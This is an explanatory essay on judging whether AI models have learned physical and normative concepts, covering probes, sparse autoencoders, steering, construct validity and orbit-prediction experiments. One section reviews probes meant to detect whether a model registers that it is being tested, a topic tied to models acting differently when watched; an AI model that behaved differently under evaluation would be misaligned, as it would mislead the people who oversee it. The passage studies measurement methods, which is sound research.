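# How to Tell Whether an AI Model Has Learned a Concept Correctly: Physical and Normative Concepts

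## What is a concept inside a model, and what could make it correct?

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. As it learns, it starts to treat many different inputs alike. For example, it may respond in the same way to descriptions of one bridge in a dozen languages, or to insults that share no words. AI researchers explain this by saying that the model has formed concepts. A concept is what a model or a person uses to group cases and draw inferences about them. Somebody with the concept "water" groups rain with tap water and expects either to put out a candle. A model has learned a concept correctly if it groups the right cases and draws the right inferences, so we also need to ask what makes a case the right one.

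This matters in practice because people give models instructions in terms of concepts. A rule against helping with cruel acts does little if the model's concept of cruelty covers only acts that draw blood. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues argue that humans and AI systems need to align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values.

Technical definitions of "concept" vary. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a concept as a set of rules that describe objects, so "haiku" is a concept but the fact that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809 is not. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) treats it as a hidden variable, such as tense or topic, that has a fixed list of values and helped to produce the text. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept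 more loosely as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not humans have a name for it. A model can be wrong under the first definition by breaking the rules, but the survey's definition does not by itself provide a standard for judging a concept right or wrong.

### Reading and changing what is inside

As a model processes a text, each layer turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. A list of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and much research is based on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of "furriness". The further the point lies along the furriness direction, the more strongly the model represents the input as involving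 fur. Barez and colleagues regard this idea as a useful approximation with exceptions, since some concepts seem to lie along curved surfaces instead.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations rather than from the text itself. To build one for water, a researcher collects texts that mention water and texts that do not, records the activations *h* for each, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w · h + b* is high for the water texts and low for the rest. The probe's accuracy on new texts is the concept's decodability. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares probing to working out from a brain scan whether somebody believes a claim.

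In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction *v* to the activations while the model is running and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers often compute *v* by subtracting the average activations for one set of prompts from the average for a contrasting set. If adding the "water" direction makes the model write about rivers, the direction has some causal influence on what the model writes. Adding it may have other effects too.

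Unlike a probe, which finds only what somebody thought to look for, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network whose encoder expands the model's activations into a much longer list of features. A penalty during training keeps nearly all of these features at zero, and a decoder rebuilds the original activations from the few that remain. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders at the AI company Anthropic on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so they may have missed up to 35%. About 65% of the largest autoencoder's features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

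The features have no names, so somebody has to read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and propose what they have in common. *From Found to Designed* (2026) reviews research showing that only a fraction of features consistently recur when researchers repeat the training from a different random start, so the list of features is not a fixed inventory of the model's concepts.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

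The best-known Claude 3 Sonnet feature is the one Templeton and colleagues labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". Beckmann and Queloz use it to work out what evidence would justify saying that a model has a concept. They begin with sensitivity, meaning that the feature activates when the bridge comes up. It responds to references to the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on text. But a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also activate in these cases.

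So the feature also needs specificity, meaning that it activates strongly only when the bridge is present. To measure this, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). The strong activations fitted the label well, but weak ones also occurred for other San Francisco landmarks and for similar bridges.

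The feature could still be a mere correlate of the bridge, as wet pavement is of rain. Beckmann and Queloz therefore also require it to play a causal role, and the evidence for that comes from steering. When Anthropic's researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model stopped answering that it had no physical form and instead said "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

The online notes *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raise the concern that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the time when this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues reply in effect that weak activations mean little and that the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. That is reasonable as far as behaviour goes, but it means that where the concept ends depends on how much activation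 a researcher decides to count. It is even harder to measure how often the feature misses real mentions of the bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* attributes this difficulty to the lack of an unbiased way to generate texts about a given concept, and offers only a basic check, in which the feature was the most active one on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in various languages.

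### Four questions that people run together

The question "Has the model learned the concept?" can mean at least four things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

*Is the information present?* Probes address this question. Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature (*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2024). *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) defines the information that *X* carries about *Y* as *H(X) − H(X|Y)*, where *H(X)* is the average surprise in observing *X* and *H(X|Y)* is the surprise that remains once one knows *Y*. Any result above zero counts, so this requirement is very easy to meet. For example, a street map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about which ink the printer had in stock.

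Yetman holds that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and plays a causal role in the system's behaviour, and if the system can exploit that information in a way that keeps working when circumstances change a little. A causal role alone is not enough, because someone who soaks up spilled milk with a map is using the map but not the information in it. Steering provides evidence about whether a model uses the information, but a good probe score does not, since a model can carry information that it never uses.

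A model can use a concept without drawing its boundary in the right place. Yetman points out that someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Likewise, a model might use a concept of water consistently and effectively while counting vodka as water. To find such errors, a researcher needs an answer key, which is a set of labels for scoring the model's use of the concept. The key has to include awkward cases like vodka as well as easy ones like rain.

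A consistency test checks whether a model's uses of a concept fit together. Suppose a model calls the liquid in a glass water, agrees that water contains hydrogen, and then denies that there is any hydrogen in the glass. At least one of these answers is wrong, and we can tell without knowing what is in the glass, so the test doesn't need an answer key for each case. But a model can pass the test and still have the concept wrong, just as a person who believes that every clear liquid is water can apply that belief consistently.

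Herrmann and Levinstein make similar distinctions in deciding when an internal state is enough like a belief to be called one. They list accuracy, coherence and use as separate requirements, add uniformity, and treat all four as matters of degree. It seems right to treat concepts the same way. For the bridge feature, the evidence is strong on information and use but patchy on the boundary. Neither the ratings nor the steering tested whether the model's statements about the bridge cohere with one another.

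### Water, money and cruelty

What makes a boundary correct depends on the concept. "Water" is a physical concept, so facts about the physical world determine whether someone has applied it correctly. The liquid in a glass is water if it consists of H₂O, even if everyone believes it is something else.

"Money" is a social concept, so whether it is applied correctly depends on what a group does, expects or accepts. A banknote is money because people accept it as payment. One shopkeeper can be mistaken about a note that the central bank has withdrawn, but it is hard to see how a whole country could keep trading with a currency and be wrong that it was money.

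"Cruel" is a normative concept, one about how things ought to be or how people ought to judge them, but it is also descriptive. Someone who calls a man cruel to his dog claims that he makes it suffer, on purpose or without caring, and condemns him for it. Philosophers call words like this "thick" because they combine a description with a judgment. Whether "cruel" applies can depend on physical and biological facts, such as whether the dog suffers, and may also depend on social ones, such as what a nickname means among the people who use it. The physical, social and normative classes therefore overlap, and "cruel" belongs partly to each.

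The overlap makes testing harder. A model might learn only the descriptive half of "cruel" and sort acts by suffering and intent without inferring that there is a reason not to do the cruel ones. Or it might learn only the evaluative half and use "cruel" as a synonym for "bad". A probe that separates cruel acts from kind ones could score well in either case.

"Normative" has a broad and a narrow sense. Many philosophers call *every* concept normative, because any concept can be applied correctly or incorrectly. Beckmann and Queloz use this broad sense when they observe that the steered model misapplied "Golden Gate Bridge" to itself. In the narrow sense, a normative concept is about what ought to be. "Cruel" and "water" are both normative in the broad sense, but only "cruel" is normative in the narrow sense.

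### Three standards of correctness

An application of a concept could be correct because it matches the world, a community's usage, or a norm that the community may get wrong.

Physical facts mostly determine what counts as water. English speakers first had to decide which substance the word names and how much mud it may contain, but the rest is a matter of chemistry. What counts as money depends almost entirely on usage, so a researcher can find out by watching what people accept as payment.

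Whether a model has learned the concept of cruelty correctly can depend on which standard we use. In sixteenth-century London, crowds paid to watch dogs attack a chained bear, and many of the spectators presumably saw nothing cruel in it. If the standard is their community's usage, they applied the concept correctly, and so would a model that learned the word from them. But if there is a norm that communities can get wrong, the spectators were mistaken, and a model that matched them perfectly would have learned their mistake. Philosophers disagree about what such a norm could consist in, and some deny that there is one.

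Beckmann and Queloz also report an argument that training supplies a standard. On this view, a state of the model has the function of representing something if training selected it for doing so, and activating the state for anything else is an error. This works well for the bridge. For "cruel", it seems to lead back to how people use the word, because training first rewards predicting what people wrote, including what bear-baiting enthusiasts wrote.

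The third standard is hard to apply, even for those who accept it, because nobody can look up the correct labels. Every answer key for "cruel" comes from people, or from a model that learned from people. A researcher who rejects usage as the standard can still use the same key, but has to treat it as fallible evidence about what is cruel, so the model is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with the key.

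### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as personality traits. The central requirement for such measurements is construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended concept. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. It applies to probes as much as to questionnaires, so a researcher who interprets a probe's output as a measure of how cruel an act is must defend that interpretation.

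One kind of support is convergent evidence, which is agreement with other measures of the same thing. If a probe for cruelty works, its scores should rise and fall with the model's own answers about which acts are cruel, and with people's ratings. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) notes that when measures disagree, they may not be measuring the same concept.

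Discriminant evidence is evidence that a score does not depend on attributes other than the one it is meant to measure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a depression test, which should not turn out to be a test for anxiety. The two conditions often occur together, so we cannot require their scores to be unrelated. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) states the requirement for probes more carefully, saying that the score should not depend on the other attribute, which Klein calls a nuisance, *once the target is held fixed*. In a restaurant review, for example, rewriting only the sentence about the food should not change the score for service. For cruelty, an obvious nuisance attribute is violence, and a fair test would compare acts that are equally cruel but differ in how much blood they involve, including surgery, which is bloody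 but usually kind.

A model can also agree with people for the wrong reasons. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026), which concerns models that label texts for social scientists, takes up the psychologist Samuel Messick's 1995 requirement that a valid score arise from the process the concept specifies, not from surface features that correlate with it. A model that labels a story "cruel" because it contains the word "whip" may often agree with human readers without assessing whether anyone suffered or whether anyone cared.

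Psychologists developed these tools for concepts that are hard to define, but the tools work best when researchers roughly agree on what they are measuring. Researchers have that agreement about water, but two careful groups of raters may give different answers about cruelty or fairness because they hold different views of what the concept is, and a probe cannot match both sets of answers.

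## Does a successful probe show that the model has the concept?

Even when everybody agrees on the labels, a probe that predicts them accurately may not be measuring the concept they stand for. For example, few people would dispute which biographies describe surgeons and which describe nurses. Probes can tell the two apart almost perfectly from a model's activations, but some do so partly by detecting whether the person is a man.

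### Training and testing a probe

To test whether a model distinguishes surgeons from nurses, a researcher can fit a probe to one layer's activations on a few thousand short biographies labelled by occupation. The activations can be taken from the last token or averaged over all tokens, and a standard method such as logistic regression finds the probe's weights. The researcher then scores the probe on biographies that weren't used to fit it.

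That last step is essential because a layer usually has more activations than the researcher has texts, which makes it easy to find weights that separate almost any two groups of texts. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts on an image classifier, using 50 pictures with each concept and 50 without. Every probe classified all of its training pictures correctly, but the average accuracy on new pictures was 81%.

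Many studies report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of the percentage correct. In this example, the AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen surgeon a higher score than a randomly chosen nurse, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Researchers usually try several layers and fitting methods and keep the probe that scores highest.

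### The probe may learn the task itself

A probe is itself trained, so a high score may reflect what the probe has memorised rather than how the model organises its activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word one of the same 45 labels and used that label wherever the word appeared. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

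A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer, which can learn more complicated rules, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on grammar, but the second could learn nonsense almost as well. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores selectivity. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4).

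The method assumes that the activations contain nothing that helps with the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its own probe scored 74% on a control task of this kind, even though other tests had suggested that it was the most selective probe in the comparison. Activations carry information about which word the model is processing, so success on the control task is not entirely due to the probe.

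Researchers still use control tasks, but they now design them around the shortcut a probe seems likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies probes to successive states in a model's step-by-step reasoning. A probe could do well there just by detecting how far along the chain a state is, so one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed that control, so they were detecting something besides position.

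### Equally accurate probes can measure different things

A probe can pass these controls and still respond to something that merely tends to accompany the concept. Klein shows that accuracy cannot rule this out. The argument compares a probe whose score is *T* with one whose score is *T* + 0.5*N*, where the target *T* is 1 for a surgeon and 0 for a nurse, and the nuisance attribute *N* is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman.

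| Biography | *T* | *N* | Score *T* | Score *T* + 0.5*N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, woman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nurse, man | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Surgeon, woman | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Surgeon, man | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both scores rank every surgeon above every nurse, so both have an AUROC of 1. But if somebody rewrites a male surgeon's biography to be about a woman, *T* stays at 1 while *T* + 0.5*N* falls from 1.5 to 1. Any other weight on *N* between 0 and 1 also gives an AUROC of 1 and a score that falls after the rewrite. Even a weight slightly above 1, which would put male nurses ahead of female surgeons, might go unnoticed. If one in ten surgeons is a woman and one in ten nurses is a man, only 1% of surgeon–nurse pairs would be in the wrong order, so the AUROC would be 0.99.

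Klein then tested how far real probes differ in this way. The experiment used two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four pairs of target and nuisance:

- the sentiment about service in restaurant reviews, with sentiment about the food as the nuisance
- surgeon or nurse, with gender as the nuisance
- negative sentiment in Amazon reviews, with negating words such as "not" as the nuisance
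- negative sentiment in Amazon reviews, with first-person words such as "I" as the nuisance

Klein built 70 ordinary probes for each pair and model by varying the layer and the fitting method. In the most strongly correlated training data, the target and the nuisance went together in 90% of texts. For gender this is close to real life, since in the original collection of biographies 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

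The main test changed only the nuisance and measured how much the score moved. For the biographies, a language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names, and changed nothing else. People wrote the restaurant edits. Two language models then checked whether each edit had changed the nuisance and left the target alone, and Klein used only edits that both models accepted. As a placebo, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms to see how much the score moves when neither attribute changes.

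For Qwen, 65 of the 70 occupation probes were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, which had an AUROC of 0.998. Yet changing the gender moved the scores of those 65 probes by 0.09 to 0.42 of the average gap between surgeons and nurses. Irrelevant edits had a larger effect on the restaurant probes. Among those equivalent to the best one, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the *service* score by 0.54 to 0.83 of the gap between good and bad service. The median effect of placebo edits was between 0.01 and 0.06.

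More accurate probes were not reliably less sensitive to the nuisance. The rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the pair and the model. Checking that a probe responds to the target did not help much either. All of the most accurate restaurant probes responded almost fully to edits about service, including those that also responded strongly to edits about food. The probes had plenty of convergent evidence, which shows that a probe responds to the target, but often lacked discriminant evidence, which shows that it does not also respond to the nuisance.

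The two kinds of Amazon probe suggest that the problem comes from correlations in the probes' training data. In natural reviews, negating words are about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while first-person words are equally common in both. Yet once Klein had made first-person words correlate with sentiment in the training data, the probes relied on them at least as much as on negation. When Klein trained probes on data in which target and nuisance were unrelated, most of the systematic effect disappeared. The restaurant probes were a partial exception, since individual scores still moved, but they moved in both directions and the changes largely cancelled out.

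The obvious remedy is to balance the training data, with as many male nurses as female ones. When that is impossible, Klein recommends choosing among probes by their accuracy on cases that break the pattern, such as male nurses and female surgeons. Klein also recommends trying probes after removing from them the direction that separates men from women within each occupation. For Qwen's occupation probes, the two steps together cut the effect of gender from 0.22 to 0.03 and lowered AUROC by 0.002. For its restaurant probes, they cut the effect only from 0.69 to 0.34.

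Both remedies require somebody to think of the nuisance and label it, so a probe that ignores gender might still respond to age or a hospital's name. The edits are also imperfect. Both judges accepted 93% of the gender edits but only 41% of the restaurant edits, and one of the judges was the model that wrote the gender and Amazon edits. But the ranking of probes changed little when Klein used other filters, so the differences between equally accurate probes are probably real, even if their measured sizes are inexact.

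Other experiments suggest that the strength of the correlation matters. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied how strongly two of these were correlated. Probes recovered the individual concepts about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, but did worse at higher ones. The correlation in Klein's 90% regime is about 0.8.

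Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained an image probe for "horse", collected pictures without horses that it wrongly classified as containing one, and trained a second probe with those mistakes as its positive examples. Across the 148 concepts, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy on the concept without ever having had an example of it, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. The researchers conclude that ordinary probes get much of their accuracy from things that accompany the concept. That may overstate the case, because the first probe selected the pictures used to train the second, so their directions would partly match whatever the first one measured. The images that the researchers optimised to activate the ordinary "car" probe are more direct evidence, because they featured stretches of road and vegetation.

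### How much depends on the prompt

Researchers often skip fitting a probe and instead subtract the average activations for one set of prompts from the average for another, as in steering. The wording they choose for those prompts can matter more than which model they use.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model registers that somebody is testing it. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of framing ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and used each pair with the same tasks. If the probe's direction depended only on the concept, it should have been much the same for every pair. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different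 wordings had an average similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

The wording also changed whether larger models appeared more or less aware of being tested. Two published studies disagree on this, and Noël could reproduce either result by changing the prompts. Among four Qwen2.5 models, 21 of the 36 pairs gave a positive correlation between the probe's score and model size, and 15 gave a negative one. Noël acknowledges that with only four models, chance alone would often produce both signs. However, the trend for a given pair was similar on separate halves of the test items, so each wording does seem to have its own trend. Overall, differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the scores.

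Adding more test items would hardly help, because the problem is how each model responds to each wording. Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine wordings, even if models really differ as much as the published scores suggest.

A classifier that only counted words, with no access to any model's activations, separated the "test" items in the test set from the "real use" items with an AUROC of 0.993. Words like "choice" identified the tests, which were multiple-choice questions, and words like "write" identified the real requests. Any direction that tracks the format of a prompt would therefore score well. Noël built directions using scrambled labels, which carried no information about testing, and these directions reached between 70% and 116% of the scores published for the real ones.

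This does not show that models lack a concept of being tested, and Noël does not claim it does. But researchers use the same method to find directions for refusal and truthfulness, and the standard test set for refusal is just as easy to separate by counting words.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe could be accurate, insensitive to every nuisance anyone can think of and stable across prompts, and the model might still not use the information the probe detects. Researchers test whether the model uses it by changing the model's activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a well-known method from 2021, amnesic probing. The researcher uses a probe to find the concept's direction, removes that direction from the activations while the model runs, and measures how much the model's performance drops.

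Removing a direction that a probe has found sometimes has no effect on the model's behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looks for directions that predict when a model will give up its answer. The probe scored 0.632 in one model, well above chance, and 0.710 in another, but removing the direction changed neither model's behaviour. Removal had an effect only in a third model, where the probe scored 0.778 and the rate of answer changes fell by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold score, but these results show that a statistically significant probe may have found something the model does not rely on.

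A single probe can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for whether statements are true and used a sparse autoencoder to break its direction into features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between answering "True" and "False". The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that appeared on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features that appeared only on the probe list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when they repeated the experiment with different samples (10.5% against 5.9%),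 but the three kinds of removal always ranked in the same order.

Other papers describe similar gaps. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe can often read a word's broader category from Qwen3 14B's activations, but editing the relevant directions only weakly changes the model's word choices. *Representation Without Control* (2026) presents another case in which a probe succeeds but steering fails, and argues that any claim about a model's mechanisms should require causal control.

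That condition may be too strict, because an intervention can fail even when the model does use the concept. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains one reason with a toy example. Suppose a model stores the same value *y* twice, so that its activations are (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, *y*). The old probe stops working, but a new one can read *y* from the second copy, and so can the model if it uses that copy.

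Jiang found this pattern in small models trained to track simple quantities, such as how deeply the brackets in a sequence are nested. After Jiang removed a probe's direction, a newly fitted probe regained the original accuracy in every case. So Jiang kept finding and removing directions until no linear probe did better than chance. In the two pretrained models, this eliminated 71% and 89% of task accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated under 3%. One of those models had lost just 0.02% when Jiang removed only the first direction. The two inert capitulation directions may have a similar explanation. Refitting the probe in those models would be worthwhile before concluding that they don't use the information.

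But removing more directions also damages other information. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both the intended change and the damage in BERT, an older language model, as it chose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences like "the boy with the keys … the door". The correct verb depends on whether "boy" is singular or plural, and "keys" is a distraction. Using separate probes as a check, they found that every method had a tradeoff between thoroughly changing the information about whether "boy" was singular or plural and preserving the same information about "keys". Methods that switched singular to plural were considerably more reliable than methods that tried to erase the distinction.

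Steering can also fail because the best direction for reading a concept is usually not the best direction for changing it. Suppose one activation equals *y* + *n*, where *y* is the concept and *n* is unrelated variation, and another activation equals *n*. The ideal probe subtracts the second from the first to get exactly *y*, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept affects only the first activation, so the direction for changing it is (1, 0). Pushing along the probe's direction would also disturb the second activation.

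The difference between the class averages, Δ*μ*, is generally the natural direction for steering. If both classes vary in the same bell-shaped way, the ideal linear probe follows Σ⁻¹Δ*μ*, where Σ describes how the activations vary within each class. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two in three recent models, for truthfulness and sentiment. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that none could appear more effective just by causing more disruption. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to Δ*μ* than the best direction for probing was. A researcher who steers with a probe's direction and sees little effect may therefore have used the wrong direction for steering.

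Even a successful intervention can change concepts it wasn't meant to change. Mueller and colleagues found that most features looked specific to a single concept when they only measured correlations. But when they steered the feature most closely associated with one concept, such as tense, they often changed others, such as sentiment. If steering along a "cruelty" direction makes a model condemn an act, we would still need to check that it hasn't also made the model treat the act as more violent.

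### What counts as a nuisance

Differences in how well a model's activations separate categories don't necessarily reflect a difference between physical and normative concepts. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) compared the distance between pairs of categories with the spread within each category. In one language model, the ratio was 1.41 for sentences about computer science and sentences from Shakespeare, and 1.01 for hate speech and other speech, which means practically no separation. But all the hate-speech examples and their counterparts came from the same collection of election tweets, whereas the other pair differed in topic and vocabulary. Two physical concepts might be just as hard to separate in text about a single topic. A probe can also find a distinction that average distances don't show.

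A more important difference is probably in how one can test the probes, although none of these studies set out to examine it. Klein's test requires an edit that changes the nuisance but not the target, so the experimenter has to know that the target has stayed the same. With a physical concept, this is often easy. To test a probe for mass, one can describe the same iron ball first at one metre from the observer and then at ten. The ball's mass does not depend on its distance from the observer, so the probe's score should not change. If the training texts happened to put heavy objects closer, an experimenter could write new ones in which mass and distance vary independently.

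Now suppose the probe is for "wrong" and the nuisance variable is intention. In one version of a story, a man pushes a stranger down the stairs on purpose. In the other, he stumbles into the stranger by accident and causes the same injuries. The probe gives the accident a much lower score. Some consequentialists hold that whether an act is wrong depends only on its results, and that intention matters only when we judge the man himself. On that view the probe is flawed, because it measures the man's blame as well as the act's wrongness. Most people would say that pushing somebody on purpose is wrong in a way that stumbling is not, so on their view the probe is working properly. Further experiments on the model wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about morality.

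Klein encountered a milder version of the problem in an additional test on toxic online comments, where the edits replaced references to Muslims or LGBTQ people with references to Christians or straight people. One judging model rated the toxicity as unchanged in 45% of the edits, and the other in all of them. For the gender edits to biographies, they rated the occupation as unchanged in 98% and 99% of cases. Some of the gap comes from clumsy edits, since swapping the groups in a comment about discrimination can change what the comment claims. The first judge was also stricter about restaurant service. But the judges may also have differed on whether the same insult is equally toxic whichever group it targets, as people do.

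A researcher can avoid the impasse by stipulating that intention is part of "wrong", and then check that the probe responds to intention and ignores irrelevant details such as the colour of the stairs. This test is reasonable, but it measures how well the probe fits one account of wrongness. A consequentialist could accept all the results and still conclude that the model has learned the concept incorrectly.

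## How is a physical concept checked when the true answer is known?

"Force" should be an easy concept to check, because Newton's law of gravitation lets us calculate exactly how strongly the Sun pulls on a planet. The force between two bodies is *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A researcher who simulates an orbit therefore knows the force on the planet at every moment and can score any answer a model gives.

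One can predict orbits without the concept of force. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also covers tides and falling apples. A model that predicts planets' positions accurately might have learned something like Newton's theory, something like Kepler's, or neither.

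### A model that predicts orbits but not forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It received only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

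The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer, training it further on a small new dataset, to output the force on each planet in our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. To find out what law its answers followed, they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on the distance between the planet and the sun.

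We needn't take these formulas literally, because the search returns a formula for almost any set of numbers and the transformer is unlikely to compute the cosine of a cosine. But the search could have found Newton's law if the transformer's answers had followed it. Vafa and colleagues checked this with an "oracle", a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the two most similar training cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's answers in all five samples.

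They also tried a small version of the task on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining values. They did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most predictions were poor, even though Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the models' training data. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

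### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe, to rule out the possibility that the transformer had modeled the planets correctly and only the fine-tuning on forces had gone badly. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some rules over others when a few examples are compatible with many. For example, somebody who thinks about planets in terms of mass, distance and velocity will try to explain an unfamiliar quantity in those terms. Probes usually examine a model's activations, but this one uses only the answers the model gives after fine-tuning.

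The researcher starts with a theory that assigns each input *x* a state *φ*(*x*). In Newton's theory, the state of an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researcher then makes many small datasets *D* whose labels depend only on the state, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on each, and records the predictions *m*(*x*; *D*) on other inputs. If there is a fixed list of states and every label is 0 or 1, two scores summarise the results:

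R-IB = E[ 1{*m*(*X*₁; *D*) = *m*(*X*₂; *D*)} | *φ*(*X*₁) = *φ*(*X*₂) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1{*m*(*X*₁; *D*) = *m*(*X*₂; *D*)} | *φ*(*X*₁) ≠ *φ*(*X*₂) ]

The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the two predictions match and 0 when they don't, and E is the average over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB (inductive bias towards *respecting* state) is how often inputs in the same state get the same prediction. D-IB (inductive bias towards *distinguishing* state) is how often inputs in different states get different predictions.

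As a toy example, suppose someone starts on square 1 of a row of squares and follows a list of steps. The state is the square they end on. The four walks in the table end on one of two squares, which can be labeled with 0s and 1s in four ways: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Each labeling gives a dataset, and each cell lists a model's predictions after fine-tuning on each of the four datasets, in that order.

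| Walk | Final square | Model that tracks the square | Model that tracks the length of the walk | Model that ignores the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| right, right, left | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| right, right | 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| right, stay, right | 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| **R-IB** | | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
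| **D-IB** | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The model that tracks the square makes no mistakes. Its D-IB is 0.5 because two of the four datasets give both squares the same label, so its predictions for the two squares should match on those datasets. (Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect.) The model that tracks length groups the two three-step walks together and the two shorter walks together, so it separates walks that end on the same square and groups walks that end on different squares. The model that ignores the walk has a perfect R-IB, which is why the test needs both scores.

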